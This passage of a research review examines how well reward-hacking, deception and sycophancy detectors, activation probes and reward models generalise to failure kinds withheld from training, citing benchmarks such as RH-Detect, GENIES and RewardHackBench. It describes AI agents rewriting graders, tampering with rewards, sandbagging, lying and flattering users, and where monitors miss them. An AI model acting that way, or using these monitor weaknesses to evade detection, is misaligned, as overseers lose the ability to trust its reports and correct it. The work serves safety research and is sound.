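| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 83.0% | 73.6% |

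Excluding Grok, which became unavailable before the researchers reached MALT, the four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. They lost accuracy mostly by missing more failures, with recall falling by 25 to 28 points. AUROC also fell by 8 to 12 points, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the drop. Quan and colleagues present the gap as a finding about these datasets and do not claim to know its cause. MALT and TRACE differ from the other datasets in their tasks, length, tool format, mix of failures, and how their creators elicited the hacks and checked the labels.

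All the deception examples come from MALT, which consists almost entirely of them, and the three best detectors with full coverage classified 91–92% of them correctly. Their combined accuracy on MALT and TRACE was only 80–83%, so they must have classified about 72–75% of TRACE correctly. Both datasets contain long transcripts of agents using tools, so length and tool use can't fully explain the gap.

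A detector's accuracy also depends on what it reads. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning from the transcripts, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash on a different sample. It stayed at 0.816 for GPT-5 Nano. The researchers also had a model pick out suspicious excerpts for the detector to judge. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 on excerpts it had picked itself and 0.879 on excerpts picked by GPT-5 Nano, so using a weak model to pick excerpts can make a good detector less accurate.

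### Six folds with one dataset withheld

For the held-out tests, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES or NO. In each fold, they removed one dataset, trained on the other five for a single pass, and tested the final checkpoint on the removed one. The table compares the model before fine-tuning with the average of three versions fine-tuned with different random seeds.

| Withheld dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
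|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 76.0% | 96.7% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 69.1% | 90.0% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 93.0% | 82.7% | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 88.5% | 89.3% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 57.6% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 3.71 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 76.7% | 63.1% | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| Mean | 0.859 | 0.895 | 76.8% | 79.8% | 0.55 | 1.37 |

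Mean AUROC rose by 0.036, but that gain comes entirely from Jozdien, and the average change over the other five datasets is −0.005. The gains on Matonski and TRACE are no larger than the typical variation between seeds. Treating the six datasets as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the mean change of about −0.09 to +0.16, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning would help on a seventh dataset.

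The cause of the large drop on School of Reward Hacks is unclear. Training set size does not clearly explain it, because although that fold had the smallest training set (2,354 outputs), the Jozdien fold had the second smallest and the largest gain. When School of Reward Hacks was held out, Jozdien made up more than half of the training data, so the detector may have learned clues that work only in Jozdien. Jozdien's hacked and clean outputs are not paired by prompt, so the prompt may help predict the label. Such clues are useless in School of Reward Hacks, where nearly every prompt has both a hacked and a clean answer.

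To fit each input from the agent datasets into 4,096 tokens, the researchers cut out the middle of long transcripts. Judging by the number of shortened inputs in each fold, they did this to nearly all of TRACE and about three quarters of MALT. Some of the hacks may have been in the text they removed.

These folds withhold sources, and most categories of failure appear in more than one source, so the average of 0.895 does not measure how well the detector handles categories it was not trained on. Two folds come closer to testing this, since withholding Countdown-Code also removes reward tampering and withholding MALT removes deception. The detector's AUROCs on these folds were 0.999 and 0.937, but the model scored 0.969 and 0.881 without fine-tuning, so most of its ability to recognise these failures evidently came from its original training.

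### Better ranking, worse probabilities

The log loss in the table is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. A detector that always answered 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. After fine-tuning, the average log loss was 1.37, about twice that. On TRACE it was 3.71, the same as if the detector had always given the correct label a probability of about 2.5%.

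The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a clean output), also worsened slightly, from 0.180 to 0.190, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.213 to 0.192. Quan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the ranking overall but made some errors much more confident. Matonski's AUROC, for example, rose slightly, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5 fell by ten points, so the scores had shifted even though their order was still good.

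### The same model with every source in training

When the researchers instead divided the data by prompt, so that all six datasets appeared in both training and test sets, the fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.997. The 0.10 difference between this and 0.895 is not a reliable measure of the generalisation gap, because the two figures differ in more than the split.

The random-split score of 0.997 is a pooled AUROC on 514 test outputs, while the withheld-dataset score of 0.895 is an average of six AUROCs, each calculated within one dataset. The random-split detector also trained on 4,073 outputs, compared with 2,354 to 3,911 for the withheld-dataset folds, and its data included very long transcripts that the folds excluded. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.783 on the random split and 0.859 on withheld datasets, so fine-tuning added 0.214 and 0.036 respectively. Both the final scores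 and the gains suggest a large loss on unfamiliar sources, but neither comparison gives its exact size.

### From free text to multiple choice

RH-Detect also contains multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on each format and tested it on both.

| Training | AUROC on multiple choice | AUROC on free text |
|---|---|---|
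| None | 0.587 | 0.783 |
| Free text | 0.445 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice | 0.999 | 0.492 |

Training the detector on either format made it worse on the other than it was with no training. The difference in format probably isn't the only reason. Many of the multiple-choice questions concern sycophancy, which never appears in the free-text data. The multiple-choice questions also ask which answer a model would choose instead of showing what it did on a task. A developer who trains a detector on such questions can't assume that it will recognise an agent that rewrites its grader.

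### Reinforcement learning on the hardest fold

The researchers then tried a different training method on the School of Reward Hacks fold. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability of reward hacking. If p is that number divided by 100, and f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean output, the reward for an answer is

reward = 1 − (p − f)².

An estimate of 80% for a real failure scores 0.96, and an estimate of 20% scores 0.36. This scoring rule penalises confident errors heavily, but unlike log loss, it caps the penalty.

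AUROC on the withheld dataset rose from 0.862 to 0.879 after training. The gain was not statistically significant, and it comes from one training run on one fold. Part of it may have come from the model finishing more answers rather than detecting failures better. The model gave a readable probability 61% of the time before training and 68% after, and the researchers counted every unreadable answer as 50%.

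### Compliance probes with a whole family withheld

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which divides eleven datasets into two families. The four compliance datasets are used to test whether a detector can tell if a text breaks a regulation or professional standard. They are OmniCompliance, which covers 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and TRIDENT's separate sets for finance, law and medicine. The seven safety datasets are used to test whether it can tell if a prompt or response is harmful. The families are defined by subject, so each may contain several mechanisms, but withholding one removes a whole type of judgement from training.

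Their probe is very simple. They averaged a small language model's activations over compliant or safe texts (ā₊) and over violating or unsafe texts (ā₋), and scored each new text by how far its own activation vector a(x) lies along the line between the two averages:

d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / ‖ā₊ − ā₋‖, score(x) = a(x) · d.

When the researchers withheld one dataset at a time, the probes' mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes built from the same dataset they were tested on. Random directions, given the same search for the best layer, averaged 0.557. But a classifier that only counted words also scored 0.728, so the activation probes did no better than word counts on average across the eleven datasets.

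When a whole family was withheld from training, performance fell to near chance. Probes built from compliance data had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on safety data, about the same as the random directions. Probes built from safety data had a mean of 0.476 on compliance data, with large differences between datasets.

| Compliance dataset | Same dataset in training | Only this dataset withheld | All compliance data withheld |
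|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.976 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.837 | 0.737 | 0.294 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.777 | 0.549 | 0.314 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.916 | 0.917 | about 0.51 |

The paper describes all three TRIDENT sets as below chance, but its mean implies about 0.51 for medicine. The score on OmniCompliance did not drop when the other compliance datasets were also removed from the training data, which suggests that the probe was not relying on them. Probes built from individual safety datasets scored between 0.560 and 0.875 on OmniCompliance, while the probe built from TRIDENT finance scored 0.439. By this measure OmniCompliance belongs with the safety data, so a grouping that looks natural to a person may not match what a detector has learned.

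The collapse is also partly a weakness of this probe. The researchers tested WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained to detect harmful content. On TRIDENT finance, where the safety-trained probe scored 0.294, they scored 0.874 and 0.854. This isn't a controlled test, because their developers used tens of thousands to about a million labelled examples and nobody deliberately withheld compliance cases. But it suggests that larger detectors can transfer something useful from safety to compliance. Both models would still have needed new thresholds, because at their default settings they caught only 6% and 8% of OmniCompliance violations.

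### What a score below chance means

An AUROC of 0.294 means that the detector rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant text only 29.4% of the time, so it tends to rank the two classes in reverse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the finance test set has 61 texts of each kind, and random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05.

A reversal happens when a feature that goes with failure in the training data goes with clean outputs in the new family. Suppose a detector trained on hard-coding and grader rewriting learns that cheating agents end with a confident report that every test passed, while honest agents more often admit that something is broken. The developer then tests it on sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could. The sandbagging agents report that they failed and the honest agents report success,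 so the detector gives the sandbagging agents its lowest suspicion scores.

Reversing all the scores would turn 0.294 into 0.706, so the activations contain useful information about the new family. But an operator would need labelled examples of that family to discover that the order is wrong, and reversing the scores would ruin the detector on the failures it already handles. Averages can also hide a reversal, since one fold at 0.3 and another at 0.7 average to 0.5, which is chance level, even though the detector is far from guessing on either.

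### A good score without reading the rule

Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether compliance detectors use the rule they are supposed to apply. When they deleted the rule from every OmniCompliance case and rebuilt the probe, AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955, so the probe was recognising scenarios that sound like violations.

They then wrote cases in which the scenario alone did not determine the answer. For example, one rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second rule swaps the two limits. In one scenario, a bank makes simplified checks on a retail account holding $2,500, and in another it does so on an institutional account holding the same amount. The first rule forbids this for the retail account and allows it for the institutional one, and the second rule does the opposite. Each rule and each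 scenario therefore appears once with each label.

Across 200 such sets of four cases, the existing probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54, and the best probe retrained on these cases reached 0.670. An 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately. It scored 0.849 when it could reason first, but it was tested this way on only 40 of the sets.

Grader rewriting is similar, since editing a test file is legitimate if the user asked for it. A detector that ignores the user's request could still do well on a held-out dataset in which nearly all edits to test files are hacks.

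### Probes across kinds of lying and sycophancy

The most direct tests on related kinds of failure use probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophancy into two types. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral but adopts the user's opinion under the same pressure. The researchers generated both sets of conversations the same way and balanced their length, so the sets differ much less in source than public datasets do.

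| Model | Trained and tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Same type | 0.93–0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual, then opinion | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion, then factual | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same type | 0.91–0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual, then opinion | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion, then factual | 0.70 |

A probe trained on one type of failure worked almost as well on the other in Gemma but lost most of its accuracy in Llama. Whether two failures are similar enough for a probe to transfer between them therefore depends on the model. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between the sets of conversations may remain. With only two models and two types of failure, it is also hard to guess which result is more typical.

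Detectors trained to spot ordinary falsehoods work less well on sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the other four, but they scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on several of the types together scored 0.74 on sycophancy before the model was trained to be a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

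In another of their datasets, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This reversal is roughly what one should expect, since the probe learned to treat true statements as lies.

A single probe trained on every type, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has a general representation of truthfulness, which training on one type fails to find. This is reasonable, but because the combined probe was trained on every type, its results are not evidence that it would work on a new one.

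They also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). For probes with weight vectors w_A and w_B, it is

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is good at detecting the new failure and probe A's scores closely follow B's, then A must be fairly good too. Calculating the similarity requires a probe already trained on the new failure, so it helps to explain transfer after the fact but can't predict performance on a failure nobody has labelled.

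The lowest scores come from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which trained probes on direct factual lies and tested them on four other kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows results for logistic regression on an earlier and a later layer. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on half of each test dataset. That probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive.

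| Kind of lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving an answer it believes is wrong, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous procedure | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

On the last kind, the probe caught at most 1% of the lies at its default threshold, probably because these lies resemble polite refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge. More complex probes did about as badly on this dataset, with AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.16, so the training data seem to matter more than the probe's complexity.

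Results look much better when only the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history (AUROC 1.0). *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the surface structure shared by all the lies, and leaves testing on other formats to future work.

A possible response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while matching probes to kinds of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the test results. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that operators can achieve much of the gain if they know the kind of deception in advance, but they would not know this for a new kind of failure.

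### Reward hacking with a category withheld

Few studies directly test whether reward-hacking detectors work on categories of hacking left out of their training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a detector trained on sycophancy also works on excessive length, and vice versa, but that a detector needs training data on gamed coding tests to catch them.

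Other studies use "generalisation" to mean something narrower. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model fine-tuned entirely on School of Reward Hacks from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on models fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward hacking data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the probes' F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The mixtures were new, but all the hacks came from School of Reward Hacks. The training labels also recorded which model wrote each text, not whether the text contained a hack.

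*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a detector with 14 million parameters that matches a leading language model's AUROC at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper's data come from three agent models, and it lists performance on other models as untested.

RH-Detect's data would already support a better experiment. School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien each contain padded answers, gamed evaluations and clean outputs. A developer could train a detector on the padded answers from both datasets and test it on the gamed evaluations from both, which would test it on a new kind of hack from familiar sources. The tasks would still change somewhat, since Jozdien's padded answers are about literature and its gamed evaluations are about code.

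## What held-out tests show for reward models

In GENIES, Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of datasets. For each instruction, the better response is the one that follows it. In some dataset pairs, the test data differ from the training data in subject, difficulty or language. In others, the test data check whether the reward model makes a specific mistake, such as preferring a flattering answer. Every test used a dataset withheld from training, but only the tests for specific mistakes resemble withholding a kind of failure.

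The main model was LLaMA-30B, an open language model from 2023, fine-tuned on about 650 examples in each run. It often still performed well when the subject changed. After training only on Python programming, it chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history (90% according to an appendix). Models with equally narrow training did much worse on most of the datasets designed to test for mistakes.

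| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Untrained baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Python | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Maths | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

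The baseline again picks the more predictable response, and the ceiling is the score of a model trained on the test task itself. The ceilings are all above 90%, so the failures are not due to a lack of ability. The model trained on puzzles nearly always chose the tempting wrong answer, but the same training gave almost perfect results on sycophancy.

### Why the models failed

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward models had learned to favour personas that are common in internet text. A model that favours a helpful, knowledgeable persona would do well on US history, because such a person would answer as instructed. It would do badly when the instruction is to give a wrong answer.

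The main evidence is a comparison with the untrained baseline. Across the 69 tests, the trained models' accuracy correlated with the baseline's at 0.7. The trained models chose the same response as the baseline in 70% of examples, more often than they chose the correct response (66%). If the baseline were right 60% of the time, for example, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 53% of examples.

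This overlap may arise because both make mistakes on examples that are too hard for the language model, but the ceiling was close to 100% in most tests and hardly correlated with accuracy. The reward models may also have learned to use predictability as a shortcut, since the more predictable response was correct 78% of the time in the training data for the changes of subject, difficulty and form. If so, they should match the baseline's mistakes most closely when the more predictable response had been correct most often in training, but the correlation was only 0.2.

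The researchers also trained models on datasets in which the more predictable response was usually wrong. A model that had learned predictability as a shortcut should have preferred unpredictable responses, and done well where the baseline did badly. They found no correlation. This counts against the shortcut explanation, although these datasets were narrow and may have contained easier shortcuts.

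They favour the explanation that fine-tuning picks out features that were common in the original training text, such as agreeableness, more readily than rare ones. They call their evidence for this weak, and none of these tests measured a persona directly.

As model size increased from 3 to 30 billion parameters, average accuracy improved when the subject, difficulty or form changed, but not on the tests for specific mistakes. The larger models' errors also overlapped more with the baseline's. The 7-billion-parameter model's results had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the largest model, so a developer can find many of the weak points with less compute by testing the smaller one.

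### The fifteen hardest tests

Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from 15 varied tests on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised badly, and tried seven training methods on it. Mass Mean Shift did best. Much like Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe, it judges responses by the direction between a model's average activations for good and bad ones. Its differential elicitation (the gain over the untrained baseline as a share of the ceiling) was 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% compared with 86% for Mass Mean Shift, so a developer who relied on a random split would have picked the method that generalised worse.

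The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because these 15 tests were chosen for its poor results on them. The two methods tied at 7% across all the changes of subject, difficulty and form, and Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9% on the tests for specific mistakes. Nearly two thirds of Mass Mean Shift's lead on the benchmark also comes from one test, in which the better response is always shorter in the training data and always longer in the test data. The published scores imply that on this test the fine-tuned model got almost every pair wrong and Mass Mean Shift got about 60% right. That is little better than guessing, but the differential score is large because the baseline also got almost every pair wrong.

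Even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 tests. Its lowest result was on the questions that ask for a wrong answer, where its score corresponds to an accuracy of about 11%. Another of the six appears to test whether the model can pick the Reddit comment that got more votes. People find this hard too. An undergraduate who checked a sample agreed with the labels on only 14 of 23 pairs, so a low score on this test is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward model.

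Clymer and colleagues also found that a few leaked examples can undo the effect of withholding a dataset. When they replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test dataset, accuracy on one sycophancy dataset rose sharply. A developer who overlooked a few flattering responses in the training data could therefore report good generalisation to a failure that the model had been trained on. The test on response length was much less sensitive. The model still scored short responses higher when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones.

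### Newer reward models on thirteen patterns

RewardHackBench covers newer models but a different set of failures. Liu and colleagues tested eight publicly available reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. The table shows the eight models' average result for each pattern.

| Pattern | What is wrong with the hacked response | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
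|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 77% | 34% | 98% |
| Legalese padding | Adds legal jargon without substance | 78% | 61% | 87% |
| Citation inflation | Adds real or generic citations that give no support | 71% | 46% | 96% |
| Missing elements | Omits part of a legal test | 62% | 46% | 79% |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 97% | 87% | 100% |
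| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning to suit the user | 84% | 51% | 99% |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives disclaimers instead of an answer | 87% | 64% | 99% |
| Hedge stripping | Drops caveats the answer needs | 60% | 21% | 77% |
| Neighbour drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | 67% | 45% | 90% |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 68% | 43% | 96% |
| Confident errors | States false things fluently | 72% | 62% | 81% |
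| Subtle errors | Has a real flaw under polished writing | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Crafted distractors | Is engaging but ignores the instruction | 66% | 43% | 87% |

A reward model can have a high average and still do poorly on one kind of failure. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest average, 84%, but preferred the good response in only 61% of the pairs with legalese padding. GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged 74% but scored only 21% on hedge stripping. It evidently scores confident answers higher than hedged ones, so a policy trained on its scores would be rewarded for dropping caveats. Size did not reliably predict the averages, since the largest model scored 79.9% and a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scored 82.8%.

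Ten of the 104 results are below 50%, but most are too close to 50% to show that a model prefers the hacked response. Each legal pattern has only 62 to 70 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. Only GRM's result on hedge stripping and the smallest Skywork model's 34% on made-up sources are more than two standard errors below 50%.

These scores show how much a model's accuracy can vary between kinds of failure, even when its average looks good. They do not measure a generalisation gap, because nobody withheld the patterns from the models' original training. The developers may have trained on similar examples, and the last five patterns come from a public benchmark for reward models.

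### Removing failure directions from a reward model

Liu and colleagues also proposed a repair, HARVE, and tested it on patterns they had not used to build it. HARVE changes only the reward head, a vector w, in reward models whose last step is linear. Such a model turns a prompt and response into a vector of activations h and computes the score r = w·h, where w is the same for every input.

1. Score the training pairs, about 20 for each legal pattern, and choose the three or four patterns with the lowest accuracy as targets.
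2. For each target pattern k, keep the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked response.
3. Subtract the good response's activations from the hacked response's in each of these pairs. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v_k.
4. Find the space that the directions span, and the matrix P that extracts the part of any vector lying in that space.
5. Replace w with w_new = w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

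Suppose the reward head is w = (3, 1), a good response has activations (1, 2), and a hacked one has (2, 1). The good response scores 5 and the hacked one scores 7, so the model ranks the hacked response higher. The difference between the activations is (1, −1), and the part of w along that direction is Pw = (1, −1). With α = 1, the new head w − αPw is (2, 2), and both responses score 6. With α = 1.25, the new head is (1.75, 2.25), and the good response scores 6.25 while the hacked one scores 5.75.

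In general, Pw_new = (1 − α)Pw. An α of 1 removes the chosen directions' effect on the reward, and a larger α reverses it. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight models, so every edit penalises features that the original model rewarded. Good responses with those features will lose points too. The directions are also rough estimates, each based on nine pairs on average and sometimes only three.

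### Targeted and untargeted patterns

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The off-topic group combines neighbour drift and instruction drift, and the style group combines the last three patterns in the previous table. Liu and colleagues used both groups only for testing. The figures for the other legal patterns come from subtracting the targeted, off-topic and style pairs from the published totals.

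| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Other legal patterns | Off-topic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | −2.5 | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| GRM, 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | −5.9 | +18.1 | +2.1 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | −4.4 | +8.8 | +1.0 |
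| Skywork, 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | +1.1 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Mean | | +24.0 | −1.3 | +5.7 | −1.1 |

The edit removed 64% of the errors on the patterns it was built from, compared with 17% of those on off-topic responses, and it slightly increased the errors on the style group. Two models account for more than three quarters of the total off-topic gain. Both started near chance on that group, but so did the small InternLM2 model, which gained only 3 points.

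The other legal patterns come closest to a leave-family-out test. They share the targeted patterns' subject matter, and GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked responses in both. Accuracy on them started at about 90%, which left little room for improvement but some for harm, and the two strongest edits did the most harm. A separate experiment in the paper had more favourable results, with accuracy rising by 16.7 points on targeted patterns and 2.1 on untargeted ones.

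The paper's text gives an average targeted gain of 21.1 points, but its table gives a simple mean of 24.0. Weighting by each model's number of test pairs gives 23.7, so weighting does not explain the difference. The targeted gain is about four times the off-topic gain whichever figure is used. The text and table also differ on accuracy across all the untargeted patterns together, which rose for every model according to the text but fell for three in the table.

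Liu and colleagues also claim that the edit transfers to RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, code, maths and safety questions. The table shows an average gain of 5.3 points there, about half of it from RM-Mistral. But they chose α partly using RM-Bench results, so the benchmark was not fully held out.

Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good responses, and removed only that direction. If all the hacks relied on a polished style, this should have improved accuracy on every pattern. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on targeted patterns and rose by 0.1 points on the others. At least for this measure of style, a single correction does not fix several kinds of failure.

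### Transfer between kinds of toxic text

Toxic language offers another test because existing classifiers divide it into kinds. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They trained copies of several small language models to be less toxic and had each original and its copy complete the same prompts. They then trained a reward model to score the detoxified copy's completion above the original's.

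Their method pays extra attention to pairs that the reward model gets wrong or nearly wrong. For a pair with scores r₁ for the better completion and r₂ for the worse, one version of the ordinary loss is

max(0, M − (r₁ − r₂)),

which is zero once the better completion leads by at least M. The method adds a second loss for the difficult pairs, with a larger required lead, and a separate part of the reward model that learns only from those pairs. The threshold for "difficult" changes during training, so that the model corrects clear errors first and closer calls later.

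The cross-subtype test measured how well a reward model trained on one kind of toxicity (obscenity, threats, insults or identity attacks) worked on the others. Training on identity attacks transferred well to obscenity, while threats had the least in common with the rest. The paper reports the accuracies only as a heat map. It gives no matching results for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that the extra attention to difficult pairs helps with a new kind of toxicity.

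Good transfer may also mean that the kinds overlap. A slur, for example, can be both obscene and an identity attack. If the training data for identity attacks contained many obscene comments, the model had already seen obscenity. Threats are also rare, so the results for them are less certain.

The evidence for the method is better when the training and test text come from different sources. The researchers trained on completions by Pythia-410M, a small language model, and tested on 10,000 human comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. Accuracy was 82.5% with the extra attention to difficult pairs and 77.0% without it. However, the comments included the same kinds of toxicity as the training text.

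### Training on failures the reward model reveals

Developers can also search for failures before anyone has named them and add them to the training data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search. As a language model trained to give good responses writes an answer, REFORM looks at the five most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. This produces responses that should be good but score badly. To find bad responses that score well, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for tokens that raise the reward.

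Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, and kept the responses it ranked wrongly. They added these responses, correctly ranked, to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. For one dataset, the training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

The REFORM paper tested its reward models by altering the good response in each test pair in one of four ways: adding unnecessary text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. It measured the relative drop in accuracy, (A − A′) / A, where A is the accuracy on the original pairs and A′ is the accuracy after the change. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models and models trained with RRM, an earlier method that used about seven times as much data. But REFORM did slightly worse than the alternatives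 on capitalised words.

These four changes were not strictly new to the reward model. One of the discovered failures printed in the paper is a refusal with strange capitals and misspelt words, which the reward model had scored too low. Pathmanathan and Huang did not sort the discovered failures into kinds or remove any kind before testing, so the result does not show how well REFORM handles kinds of failure it did not discover. The result on capitalisation was slightly worse even though the reward model had seen some capitalised examples.

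The test also measures only one of the two possible errors, marking down a good response because of a superficial change. The other error, giving a high score to a bad response, is more dangerous for reward hacking because training then amplifies it. REFORM trains on both kinds of error, but testing for the second would require altered versions of the bad responses.

When the researchers retrained the reward model from scratch, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new failures alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, almost the same as guessing.

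### The number of families in training

Training on more kinds of failure may help a reward model with kinds it has not seen. A feature such as length may separate good from bad responses in one family of failures but not in five, so the model may have to learn something the families share. But it could also learn a separate shortcut for each family. These experiments don't settle the question, because none of them varies the number of families while keeping the amount of data the same.

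*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes data that could be adapted to test reward models on kinds of failure they were not trained on. Its benchmark, PreferenceHack, pairs correct answers with wrong ones that have misleadingly appealing features. In the text half, the wrong answers are longer, more neatly formatted or more positive in tone. The image half applies similar biases to descriptions of pictures. The benchmark has six sets, each with 80 examples for adapting the reward model and 920 for testing it.

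The paper's own method adapts a language model by averaging its activations over the examples and inserting the averages when the model judges a new response. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the standard. In the benchmark's standard procedure, the 80 examples show the same bias as the test, so a good result means the model can quickly learn to resist a known bias. The benchmark could test a withheld family of bias by giving the model examples of length bias and testing it on formatting bias.

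RewardHackBench also has enough groups to vary the number of families used in training. A developer could withhold the off-topic group and train on one, two, three or all four of the others, using 190 pairs in total each time. There are 15 ways to choose the training groups, so withholding each of the five groups in turn would take 75 training runs per random seed. If accuracy on the withheld group rose with the number of training groups, variety would be the likely reason, since the amount of data would be the same. The developer would still have to check the result within each source, because three of the groups come from legal material and the other two do not.

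## Whether held-out scores carry over to training and deployment

A held-out test uses outputs collected beforehand, but a policy trained on a reward model's scores shifts towards whatever scores highest. By the end of training, its outputs may resemble nothing in the test, even if the test was accurate for the initial policy.

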